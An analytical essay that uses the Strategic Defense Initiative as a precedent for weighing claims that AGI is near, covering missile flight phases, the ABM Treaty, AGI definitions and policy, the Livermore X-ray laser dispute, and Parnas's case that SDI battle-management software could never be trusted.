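# The Strategic Defense Initiative as a Precedent for Doubting Claims About Artificial General Intelligence

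## Missile defense, AGI and the argument from past failures

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a US research program to develop a defense against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced it on March 23, 1983, in a televised speech that called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The next day Senator Edward Kennedy mocked Reagan's "Star Wars" schemes, and the program became known by that name. The Clinton administration downgraded and renamed it in 1993. By then the government had spent about $30 billion on SDI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012), without building a shield. The *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, which supports missile defense, credits SDI with great technical advances but concedes that the country "stopped far short" of Reagan's goal.

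Some critics of military technology now cite SDI as a reason to doubt large claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. SDI's defenders reply that it put pressure on the Soviet Union even though it never worked. The dispute raises the questions of whether SDI's failure gives reason to doubt that AGI is near, and whether it matters strategically if AGI is not near, given that governments can react to a promised technology as well as to a working one. The answers depend a good deal on why the missile shield failed, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how missiles fly.

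### Where a defense can strike a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's 2025 report *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* divides such a flight into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn and the missile climbs. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for another 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and lasts about a minute.

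In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Carter (1984) analyzed the case that mattered to SDI, a future Soviet missile with the engines of the American MX. Its three stages burn for 55, 55 and 60 seconds and carry the payload to about 200 kilometers. The payload is carried on a "bus", a small maneuvering vehicle with ten warheads aboard. Over the next 500 seconds or so, the bus releases the warheads one at a time, adjusting its course before each release, and puts out decoys. By about minute eleven, the defense faces ten small, tough warheads and many decoys instead of the one large, hot, fairly fragile target it faced at minute three.

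Striking early is appealing because a hit at any moment before burnout would make everything aboard the missile fall far short of the United States. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 of these boosters in 1984, and more than two-thirds of them carried multiple warheads. Decoys are also less of a problem in the boost phase, because a fake booster would have to give off as much heat as a real one. But the defender has only the few minutes before burnout to find and hit the missile from space, over enemy territory, and the attacker can shorten that time. Carter cited studies for the Defense Department which found that a booster about the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometers, if its designers gave up a quarter of the payload. At that height it would still be inside the atmosphere, which some beam weapons cannot penetrate.

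Midcourse gives the defender more time but makes the warhead hard to find. With no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, a balloon of aluminized plastic follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can build balloons that look like warheads, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. A defender who cannot tell them apart has to shoot at everything and may run out of interceptors. The atmosphere eventually strips away the light decoys, but the American Physical Society points out that this happens only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. Defenses that rely on this can protect little more than a city or a command post.

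SDI was meant to attack missiles in every phase of flight. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* argued that no single layer need be perfect, because each one leaves fewer targets for the next. If three layers each stop 80 percent of what reaches them, only 0.8 percent gets through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But in an attack with 10,000 warheads, fewer than each superpower deployed during the Cold War, 80 would still arrive, and the physicists estimated that a single one over a major city could kill a million people. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. If one kind of decoy fools the sensors of two layers, the second adds little protection.

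### Mutual vulnerability and the ABM Treaty

Even a working missile shield would have upset mutual assured destruction, the strategy both superpowers relied on, which US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara embraced in 1965. Under this strategy, each side keeps enough weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can gain by striking first as long as both populations stay exposed to attack.

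Missile defense disturbs mutual deterrence in two ways. A rival that fears its missiles will no longer get through can build more. And a mediocre shield that would be useless against a full attack might cope with weakened retaliation from a country that has just lost most of its missiles on the ground. The shield's owner therefore has more reason to strike first in a crisis, and the rival, knowing this, has more reason to fire before it loses the chance. McNamara warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 that defenses could provoke both an arms race and a first strike, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, but Kosygin rejected the reasoning.

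Five years later his government signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which rested on half of it. The preamble describes limits on defenses as a way to curb the offensive arms race and lower the risk of nuclear war. Each side gave up any defense of its whole territory. Each could keep two sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. Article V, which matters most for SDI, forbade both countries to develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

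People still disagree about what the treaty achieved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits it with helping to make later cuts in both arsenals possible, while Air & Space Forces Magazine complains that arms control did not stop the Soviet Union from overtaking the United States in ICBMs. The worry behind the treaty has outlived it and rests on lead times. A major weapon takes a decade or more to develop and must stay useful for at least another, so planners must guess what a rival's defenses will look like in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst. A defensive program can therefore prompt a rival to respond long before it can stop a missile. The American Physical Society holds that a defense against nuclear ICBMs gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately.

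### What AGI means, and why officials took notice

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The survey *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) quotes one of the earliest, from 1997, in which Mark Gubrud described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. It also cites a later scheme by Merrie Morris and colleagues, in which "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

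In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make AGI measurable. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10 percent, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent but got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores matter mainly for how fast they rose and how uneven they were. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that it is better to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

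Governments have not settled on a definition of AGI. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have had the Pentagon set up an AGI committee, and it defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", which could include systems that have not yet done so. The version that became law, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), requires a Pentagon committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and to report by January 31, 2027, but leaves the term undefined. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", which made official vocabulary an even worse guide to the technology. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the change does not mark any new technical milestone.

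Security officials came to care about AGI in large part because of the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of this development, says that senior members of the Biden administration then became increasingly concerned about AGI. It says the ideas also spread through Washington that AGI was close, that it would come suddenly, and that the country that reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believes all of that will treat AGI as a security problem well before it exists. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* that the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. The Trump administration is more divided, and its adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a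 harmful distraction.

### The general form of the argument

To use SDI against such beliefs is to reason from a reference class, a set of past cases that serves to estimate how a new case is likely to turn out. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Past military programs promised to transform war or security.
2. Those programs failed to deliver what they promised.
3. Claims that AGI is near resemble the claims made for those programs.
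4. So one should discount claims that AGI is near.

The opening premise needs a fair sample, because a collection of only notorious failures will always show a failure rate of 100 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares Reagan's speech with President Kennedy's pledge of May 1961 to land a man on the Moon, which came 20 days after the first American spaceflight, a suborbital trip that reached 116 miles. According to the magazine, nobody then understood the science and technology of a Moon landing, yet two astronauts walked on the Moon eight years later. The record is mixed if SDI is classed with other presidential technology pledges, but dismal if it is classed with other American missile defenses. The American Physical Society counts more than $400 billion of spending on missile defense since 1957 (in 2020 dollars) and not one system that has proven effective against ICBMs. That record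 is good evidence about the next missile defense, but whether it is evidence about AI is a separate question.

The argument also needs to define "failed" and identify why SDI failed. SDI failed by the standard of Reagan's speech. Caspar Weinberger, his Secretary of Defense, maintained that with enough money from Congress the country could have deployed the first phase of an effective system by 1993. If he was right, SDI failed partly for lack of funding, and its failure is weaker evidence about the technology. The record of the following three decades, when the government spent large sums on missile defense, counts against him.

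The argument depends mostly on whether AGI resembles the earlier programs in whatever made them fail. The physicists write that civilian research usually faces a fixed problem, whereas a missile defense faces intelligent opponents who can redesign their missiles to get around it. This difference weakens the analogy, because building an AI that can do a lawyer's work is hard, but no opponent is changing the law to defeat it. A military that sends AI into battle does face such an opponent. Missile defense also has to be almost perfect before it is worth much, while an AI that does half of a job well is already useful.

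SDI may be a better guide to how people promote a technology than to whether engineers can build it. The same report attributes part of the waste to programs that began with presidential advocacy, charged political argument or a sense of urgent threat, before anyone had properly examined the ideas. Those conditions are easy to find around AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

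The conclusion leaves open how large the discount should be and what exactly is being discounted. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten programs in a well-chosen class delivered on its promise. The starting odds that a new program in that class will deliver are then 1 to 9. If direct evidence, such as test results, is five times as likely for a program that will deliver as for one that won't, the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36 percent. The past failures still count, but evidence about the program itself can outweigh them, and it should count for more as it accumulates.

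Distrust of the promoters, by contrast, is a reason only to set their claims aside. If a company would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, the announcement is no evidence that AGI is near or that it is far off.

### Whether it works, when it arrives and what rivals do

The debate over SDI and AGI often conflates whether a technology works, whether it arrives on time and whether it changes what rivals do, though these questions can have different answers.

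Whether missile defense works is a matter of degree. The ground-based system that now guards the United States hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, under scripted conditions that the Pentagon rates low in realism. It can hit a warhead in space, but nobody has shown that it could stop a real attack. Timing is a separate question, since a skeptic who is right that a promised date is absurd may still be wrong that the technology will never arrive. Reagan himself said in his speech that the task might not be finished before the end of the century.

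Rivals can react to a missile defense even when it works poorly. The American Physical Society judges the capability of current American systems to be low and likely to stay low for the next 15 years. Vladimir Putin has nonetheless announced several weapons designed to counter American missile defenses, including a heavy new ICBM, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Belief in AGI has similarly influenced policy before anyone has built it. According to Transformer, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips partly out of concern that another country might reach AGI first.

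Flight tests and benchmark scores help to show whether a machine works, and old schedules show how late it is. Evidence of how a rival judged the machine has to come from the rival's budgets, weapons programs and negotiating positions and, in the Soviet case, from archives that opened only after the state collapsed.

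## What was promised, 1983 to 1986

Most of Reagan's address on March 23, 1983, dealt with Soviet military power and the need for an American buildup. Only about a fifth of it concerned missile defense, according to The Space Review's *Ronald Reagan and a goal far, far away*. Reagan's *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), the text of that part, expresses the hope that the country could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles" before they reached American or allied soil, so that people's safety would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. Taken literally, his order was much more modest and called only for a plan: "a comprehensive and intensive effort to define a long-term research and development program".

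Reagan also qualified his hope for missile defense. He said the work would take years, "probably decades", and would bring failures. In the meantime, he promised to keep the nuclear deterrent and respect the ABM Treaty. He granted that a country with both missile defenses and offensive missiles might look aggressive. But he also told viewers that the effort held "the promise of changing the course of human history", and the public argument that followed was mostly about this hope rather than his qualifications.

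### How few people had reviewed the idea

On February 11, six weeks before the speech, Reagan had lunch with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* describes the meeting. Admiral James Watkins, the chief of naval operations, argued that defensive technology was advancing so fast that the president should back a major research effort. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, asked whether this effort could eventually lead to deployable systems, and Watkins said yes. McFarlane then polled the other four chiefs, and none dissented.

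The plan skipped the usual review by government departments, which Time judged would have slowed or stopped it. A few National Security Council staff drafted the passage in secret. One of them, Gil Rye, later wrote in SpaceNews that Reagan feared leaks and political pressure from inside and outside his administration. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, first saw the text on March 19. Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Weinberger learned the full plan only in mid-March. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for the day of the speech mentions about 72 hours of work on the text, "right down to deadline".

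The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Scramble* (1985) went further and reported that nobody had asked the Joint Chiefs for advice. The February lunch contradicts that, although the chiefs had endorsed only research. In *Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, Shultz writes that the timing of the announcement and some of the sweeping language in the drafts surprised the chiefs. He concluded that none of the officials who knew before he did had "really thought through the president's proposal". Shultz had a grievance, since the White House had kept him out. But Rye, who admired the project, also recalls that the objections in the last days were mainly about procedure, such as whether to warn the allies, and hardly touched the substance.

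McFarlane, one of SDI's main architects, later told Shultz that expecting a working defense was not his main reason for backing the project. He wanted to give scientists money and inspiration and so get the Soviet Union's attention in arms control, which SDI could do even if the defense never worked.

### The advice before and after the speech

Reagan had some technical advice before the speech. Keyworth had set up a panel of the White House Science Council to study missile defense, and Air & Space Forces Magazine calls its recommendations lukewarm. But Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, published soon after the speech, reported that a Keyworth task force had told Reagan the idea seemed technically feasible. The task force's members included Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, who had lobbied for missile defense for years. The two accounts may describe the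 same advice, since a panel can think something is feasible in principle without recommending a crash program.

High Frontier, a lobbying group led by the retired general Daniel Graham, had proposed 432 satellites carrying 50 small interceptors each. Pentagon analysts dismissed the underlying technology as "one view graph deep" (a view graph is an overhead projector slide). In April 1983 the president's Commission on Strategic Forces reported that current technology offered "no real promise" of defending the country against massive nuclear attack in the twentieth century. Michael Krepon quotes the finding in Arms Control Wonk's *SDI RIP* (2013).

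Two days after the speech, Reagan issued a White House directive ordering a review of missile defense, which had not been done beforehand. The review was meant to determine what part missile defense could play in future strategy and to guide the 1985 research budget and the five-year defense plan. The Pentagon organized two main efforts, one on technology and one on strategy.

James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led the technical study, with more than 50 scientists and engineers. Many came from the weapons laboratories or from contractors such as Raytheon and Hughes, so they knew the field and also stood to gain from a large program. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) is an unclassified summary of their work. The team planned for attacks of up to 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads. Like the Heritage Foundation, they favored a layered defense. One reason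 was that three layers, each 90 percent effective, would probably cost less than a single layer that was 99.9 percent effective, though either would let 30 of the 30,000 warheads through.

The study team thought a fresh look was justified because technology had improved since the 1960s. Lasers, particle beams and fast projectiles now offered several ways to attack a missile in its boost phase. In midcourse, sensors working at several wavelengths might tell warheads from decoys, and small homing projectiles might be cheap enough to use in large numbers. According to the summary, these advances "appear to eliminate the difficulties of midcourse intercept". Yet a few pages later it lists problems that would probably need ten to twenty years of research, and these include sorting warheads from decoys in dense clouds of objects, boost-phase interception, the survival of satellites under attack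 and software for managing the battle.

The team's formal conclusions were cautious. It judged that nobody could make an informed decision on developing a system before the end of the decade, and that an effective defense might follow in the 21st century. Its members nevertheless finished "with a sense of optimism" and wrote that scientists "may indeed" give the country what Reagan had asked for.

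A covering letter from the office of Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, expressed even more confidence, stating that American ingenuity would "make the President's vision a reality". But by September 1985 DeLauer had left the government and told the Los Angeles Times, of the plan to make nuclear weapons obsolete, that "those of us who knew what was really going on couldn't support that."

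A team of outside experts under Fred Hoffman wrote the strategy study. In *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, Hoffman (1983) warned that a nearly leakproof defense might take a very long time or "prove to be unattainable in a practical sense". He preferred to build partial defenses early and argued that they would be worth having.

A defense with four layers, each with an even chance of destroying a warhead, would let about 6 percent through. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads at American cities, some 300 would arrive, enough to destroy a very large part of the urban population. An attacker trying to destroy particular military targets, however, could not tell in advance which warheads would survive. Hoffman's team estimated that he would have to fire at least 30 at a single target, and two or three times as many to be confident of hitting it. At 30 per target,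 5,000 warheads would cover fewer than 170 targets. A defense too weak to protect cities could therefore still make a Soviet general doubt that his plan would work, which might deter him from attacking.

The argument is good on its own terms, but it depends on Hoffman's conditions that the defense survive attack, withstand countermeasures, and compete favorably in cost with additional Soviet missiles. He had no basis yet for estimating what a system would cost.

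### A budget and an organization

The administration planned to spend $26 billion on SDI over five years, a figure that came from DeLauer's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. DeLauer told the Los Angeles Times that he had pulled it out of the air because Senator Sam Nunn kept insisting on a number. He remembered starting from $2.4 billion for the first year and assuming growth of 20 to 25 percent a year, but even at 25 percent the five-year total is just under $20 billion. The $26 billion covered only research, and DeLauer thought everyone was still underestimating the cost of deployment.

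Rye recalls that the first budget proposal exceeded the cost of the Manhattan Project. A presidential directive of January 1984 named the program the Strategic Defense Initiative, and in April the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run it, under the Air Force general James Abrahamson. Much of SDIO's program was existing research brought under central management. In its first year the program could not spend its full appropriation quickly enough. By September 1985 SDIO had 1,000 proposals from universities, and the physicist Sidney Drell, a critic, warned that so many contractors and scientists would form a constituency that nobody could later shut down.

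### A goal that kept moving

Abrahamson promised less than Reagan had, saying that SDI would add to deterrence but would not be an "Astrodome over the United States". He hoped for full-scale engineering in the 1990s and deployment around 2000. The Department of State's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (June 1985) described SDI as research to determine whether and how advanced defenses could contribute. SDIO's chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody believed in a 100 percent leakproof defense.

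Reagan continued to promise protection for the population. In 1985 he told visitors to the White House that SDI might soon protect the country from missiles "just as a roof protects us from the rain". He insisted that the research was about "protecting people, not missiles" and not merely about enhancing deterrence. At other times he called SDI an insurance policy for arms reduction agreements, and in his memoirs he wrote that he had never viewed it as an impenetrable shield. SDIO also went beyond the modest version. In November 1985 it told reporters that it was leaning toward a system of seven layers and thousands of satellites, which would form a nearly perfect shield over the whole country.

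These goals call for different tests, so no single result would have counted as failure for everyone who defended the program. A shield for cities fails if a few dozen warheads get through. A defense meant to deter succeeds if Soviet planners lose confidence in their attack, which Washington had no direct way to measure. A research program succeeds if it produces knowledge, as almost any research program does, and a bargaining chip succeeds if the other side will make concessions to be rid of it. When a physicist showed that cities would still be destroyed, an official could reply that the aim was deterrence, then talk about saving lives when a senator asked why deterrence needed battle stations in space.

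Lowering a goal after studying the problem is not dishonest, and engineers could have tested Hoffman's version against his conditions. But the administration drew its public support from the larger goal. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, called the promise that cities might one day be safe the heart of the speech and its political appeal, but saw no realistic hope of keeping it. More Americans already opposed SDI than approved of it, by 53 to 41 percent in a July 1985 poll.

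Some of the exaggeration came from outside the government. Shultz blamed both advocates, who spoke of an "impenetrable shield", and opponents, who found the same words easy to ridicule. Rye complains that people misread a call for research as an announcement of imminent deployment, but he admits that the administration may have sustained this misunderstanding as a bargaining chip with Moscow.

### A laser powered by a nuclear bomb

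The most extravagant claim concerned an X-ray laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear warheads. The weapon would consist of a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. When the bomb exploded, its X-rays would strip electrons from the atoms in the rods and leave many of those atoms in an excited state. An X-ray passing an excited atom can make it release another X-ray in step with the first, so the radiation would build up along each rod and leave the end as a narrow beam, an instant before the blast destroyed the device. If each rod pointed at a different missile, one bomb might destroy many missiles.

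The X-ray laser was awkward for a president who wanted to be rid of nuclear weapons, and the administration described SDI as non-nuclear while funding the laser as a backup. Officials also argued that a Soviet X-ray laser could destroy American satellites, so the United States needed to know whether anyone could build one.

The X-ray laser's military value depended on its brightness, which is the power in the beam divided by the angle over which it spreads. A weapon has to deliver lethal energy across a great distance, so a device can produce a real laser beam and still be far too dim to serve as one. Livermore's first design was called Excalibur. Super-Excalibur, a later idea that grew out of theoretical calculations in early to mid-1984, had a much higher brightness goal, though the figures for both were secret.

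Livermore tested its laser devices underground in Nevada. Tom Ramos, a physicist on the project, recalls that shortly before the 1983 speech Teller went to tell Reagan that the laboratory had successfully tested a weapon capable of destroying nuclear weapons in space. This is one man's memory. If Teller did put it that way, he went well beyond the evidence, because the tests had shown that the devices worked as lasers, but nobody had shown that they could work as weapons.

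### What Teller and Wood told officials

The written record is better. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reviewed it in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) after Roy Woodruff, who had run Livermore's weapons programs, complained about statements that Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood had made on three occasions.

On December 22, 1983, Teller wrote to Keyworth that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction six days later. He wanted to call the agreement "qualitative", meaning that the physicists understood less than Teller implied. He also wanted to explain that they still needed critical experiments to judge whether a weapon was feasible. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, reasoning that Keyworth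 was a physicist himself and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Woodruff did send Keyworth a general status memo in January and met him briefly in February.

A year later, on December 28, 1984, Teller made larger claims in letters to Paul Nitze, whom GAO identifies as the chief arms control negotiator, and to McFarlane, by then national security adviser. He told Nitze that one Super-Excalibur module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose into its field of view. He told McFarlane that with moderate support and "considerable luck" the concept might be achieved in principle within a few years. For reasons of secrecy, GAO had to replace Teller's actual dates with phrases like this last one.

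At that point nobody had tested the Super-Excalibur concept in a nuclear explosion, and apart from early work on some components, it existed only as calculations. In a draft letter to Nitze, Woodruff wrote that at current funding Livermore could not reach even the lower Excalibur brightness in that century. He wrote that it could do so with about $150 million more a year for several years, but that a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He judged a weapon like the one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel stopped this letter as well, mainly because he objected to Woodruff asking Nitze for money. Woodruff made his case to Nitze in person for two hours but left nothing in writing, and he never got to make it to McFarlane.

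The third case is different because Wood made an error that most of Livermore's scientists shared at the time. On April 23, 1985, he briefed CIA director William Casey and claimed specific levels of laser energy and efficiency from past tests. That summer, Livermore's scientists found that the test results behind those figures were wrong. Woodruff reached most of the officials who had received copies of the briefing, but could not get a meeting with Casey.

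### The faulty measurements

The error came from the instruments. The Department of Energy, which funded Livermore, explained that the intense pulse interacted strongly with the measuring device, which cast doubt on the beam's calculated power. Because brightness depends on power, the laboratory no longer knew how far it was from a weapon.

The press reported the story in November 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test* then reported that thirty members of Congress had asked for a delay to the next test. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) rejected the charge that the instruments had a "design flaw" and saw no need for a delay, but it confirmed that the power calculations from past tests were inaccurate. The critics named in the press did not dispute that the device had lased. Livermore had briefed SDIO on the uncorrected results in June 1985 and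 had given it revised data in July.

Woodruff resigned his post on October 29, 1985. In a personnel grievance of April 1987, he wrote that Teller and Wood had given the nation's top policy makers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements, and that staying would have lent their claims his credibility. He also complained that Batzel had demoted him to an entry-level analyst's job after he resigned. The Los Angeles Times reported the story in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). The University of California, which ran Livermore, called the dispute a valid difference of opinion.

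### What the General Accounting Office found

The 1988 audit initially seems to favor Teller. GAO compared what he and Wood had told officials with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had told the same officials, and found most of the statements similar. In his January 1984 memo, Woodruff had described two of the three disputed measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Livermore's official estimates also placed Excalibur within the same period as Teller's. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether the statements were accurate.

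But GAO had taken the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking them, and it did not try to decide who was right. The comparison shows that optimism was common at Livermore but does not establish that it was justified, particularly as the laboratory wanted money for the program. GAO also found no official date for Super-Excalibur, and it did not search the official files for anything like the claim about the desk. Asked in Congress in February 1986 whether data supported that claim, Batzel answered that "there are no data at this stage of the game", and he later added that no data refuted it either. In 1989 Representative Pete Stark pressed GAO to retract the report as misleading, and GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

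Investigators for the Department of Energy reported that McFarlane, Nitze, Keyworth and other recipients did not feel misled and regarded Teller as one visionary among many. That may be so, but they received the optimistic claims on paper, while only some of them heard the main objections, mostly in conversation. One of the investigators, George Dacey, defended Batzel's right to keep Woodruff's dissent out of writing but conceded that a fuller record would have been better.

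### Tests for show and promises with dates

SDIO also showed results to the public. In September 1985 a chemical laser burned through an old Titan missile, which the testers had pressurized and anchored to the ground a short distance away. Abrahamson called it a "world-class breakthrough". Two months later the administration quietly said that it no longer considered chemical lasers promising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests*.

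Abrahamson also told senators in October of "genuine breakthroughs" on the rail gun, which was supposed to fire projectiles by electromagnetic force. That month he moved it to backup status because of what he said were budget cuts, but people inside the program said the problem was physics. James Ionson, who was in charge of the rail gun, said, "It's not a gun; you can't point it." In November Abrahamson showed a photograph of a wrecked model of a Soviet missile and presented the wreckage as damage done by the rail gun. He later acknowledged to a smaller group of reporters that a kind of air gun had done the damage.

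Some of the engineering was real. An Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead in 1984, in a project older than SDI, and scientists on both sides of the debate respected Livermore's free-electron laser, which produces its beam from accelerated electrons. Keyworth also made a serious point in October 1983 when he argued, as Physics Today reported, that mirrors able to correct for the atmosphere might let high-powered lasers stay on the ground. But officials exaggerated what each result showed. In June 1985 a weak laser beam sent from Hawaii bounced off a reflector on the space shuttle. Weinberger told a West German audience that this and other breakthroughs might make a ground-based laser defense feasible by the mid-1990s, and that the test answered the sneer that SDI would work only in good weather. But clouds still absorbed the light of every existing laser. In 1987 physicists found that beam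 weapons were orders of magnitude short of the brightness needed to defend the whole country, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*.

The table sets the main promises of these years against what happened.

| When made | Speaker | Capability | Promised date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | Reagan | Means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" | Perhaps not before 2000 | No shield when SDI ended in 1993, or since |
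| December 1983 | Teller | X-ray laser ready for engineering | Immediately | Woodruff's successor told GAO in 1988 that it still was not ready |
| From 1984 | Abrahamson | A defense that adds to deterrence | Engineering in the 1990s, deployment around 2000 | No national defense deployed by 2000 |
| April 1984 | Fletcher's team | Enough knowledge to decide on developing a system | End of the 1980s at the earliest | The Space Review judges the country no closer to a shield in 1993 than at any time in the previous decade |
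| December 1984 | Teller | Super-Excalibur brightness | Within a few years, with luck | No supporting data in 1986; still a theoretical weapon in 1988 |
| Spring 1985 | Wood | Free-electron laser with peak power near a million megawatts | Within a few years | Informed observers called his figures for progress to date wrong; no weapon followed |
| 1985 | Reagan | Protection from missiles like a roof against rain | "Soon" | Never achieved |
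| December 1985 | Weinberger | Ground-based laser defense with parts in space | Possibly the mid-1990s | No such defense was built |

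## The dispute over software that could not be tested, 1985 to 1988

Even perfect lasers and interceptors would have needed software to choose their targets. The Fletcher team expected this battle-management software to be harder to produce than any civil or military software yet completed. It became a public controversy in the summer of 1985, when a member of SDIO's advisory panel on the software resigned. He argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust such a program.

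### What the software had to do

Parnas, the man who resigned, listed the program's tasks in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). It had to warn of an attack, work out where the missiles came from and where they were going, track them, and tell warheads from decoys. It then had to assign each target to particular sensors and weapons, control the weapons in detail, and check whether each shot had destroyed its target. Some of these steps had to happen within minutes or even seconds, which left human operators little time to intervene.

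The satellites carrying the weapons would also be moving, so the program would have to keep regrouping them as they came in and out of range. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the panel that Parnas left, assumed that each satellite would have a reach of about 2,000 kilometers and cover some 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. Only 2.5 percent of the satellites could shoot at the Soviet missiles during the boost phase if all the missiles rose from one place, or about 10 percent if they rose from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers.

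Choosing which warheads to intercept could matter as much as hitting them. SDIO later proposed a tactic called adaptive preferential defense, which the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) illustrates with 2,000 warheads attacking 1,000 targets. Half of the targets face one warhead each and the other half face three. Suppose the defender has 500 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, it stops a quarter of the warheads and saves about 133 targets (a quarter of those facing one warhead and one in 64 of those facing three). If it fires them only at the lone warheads, it saves 500 targets. To do that, the software must first predict where every warhead will land and distinguish the warheads from decoys.

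### Parnas's argument

David Parnas was an unlikely critic of a weapons program. He had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and The New York Times (1985) reported that he was still a consultant to the Navy and did not object to weapons development in general. He reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting and some further thought, and on June 28, 1985, he sent SDIO his resignation with eight short essays. Parnas had seen the program from inside, but Jon Jacky had already warned of the problem in that month's issue of The Atlantic. Jacky later collected his articles of the period in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

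His argument begins with a difference between software and most other engineering. A slightly heavier truck bends a bridge slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can calculate the effect of the loads in between. Engineers can't rely on this method for software, because a small change in the input can send a program down a path that nobody has examined. There are also too many paths to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate by the computer scientist John Shore that testing every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

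Programmers get around this by trial and error. They test a program, correct it, and release it once the rate at which they find new errors is low enough for their managers to accept. Users then find more errors. Parnas thought this was the only way software ever became reliable, and that it could not be used for SDI.

A program can't aim at a target without assumptions about how the target looks and moves. The Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle, and the resulting errors might be, in David Parnas's words, "subtle but fatal". No test could reproduce a mass nuclear attack by an enemy who was also shooting at the satellites and jamming their communications. With other military systems, programmers could fix errors in the field. The Navy flew them to ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.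 But a missile attack would be over long before anyone could find the error.

Engineers knew how to write software that keeps working when parts of the system break. But Parnas had seen such software succeed only where they could predict the likely failures from experience, parts failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought none of these conditions would hold in a battle over the satellites.

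He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might still have worked perfectly in an attack. But the lack of confidence was enough to defeat Reagan's larger goal of making enemy missiles obsolete, because a government that cannot know whether its shield works cannot safely give up the threat of retaliation.

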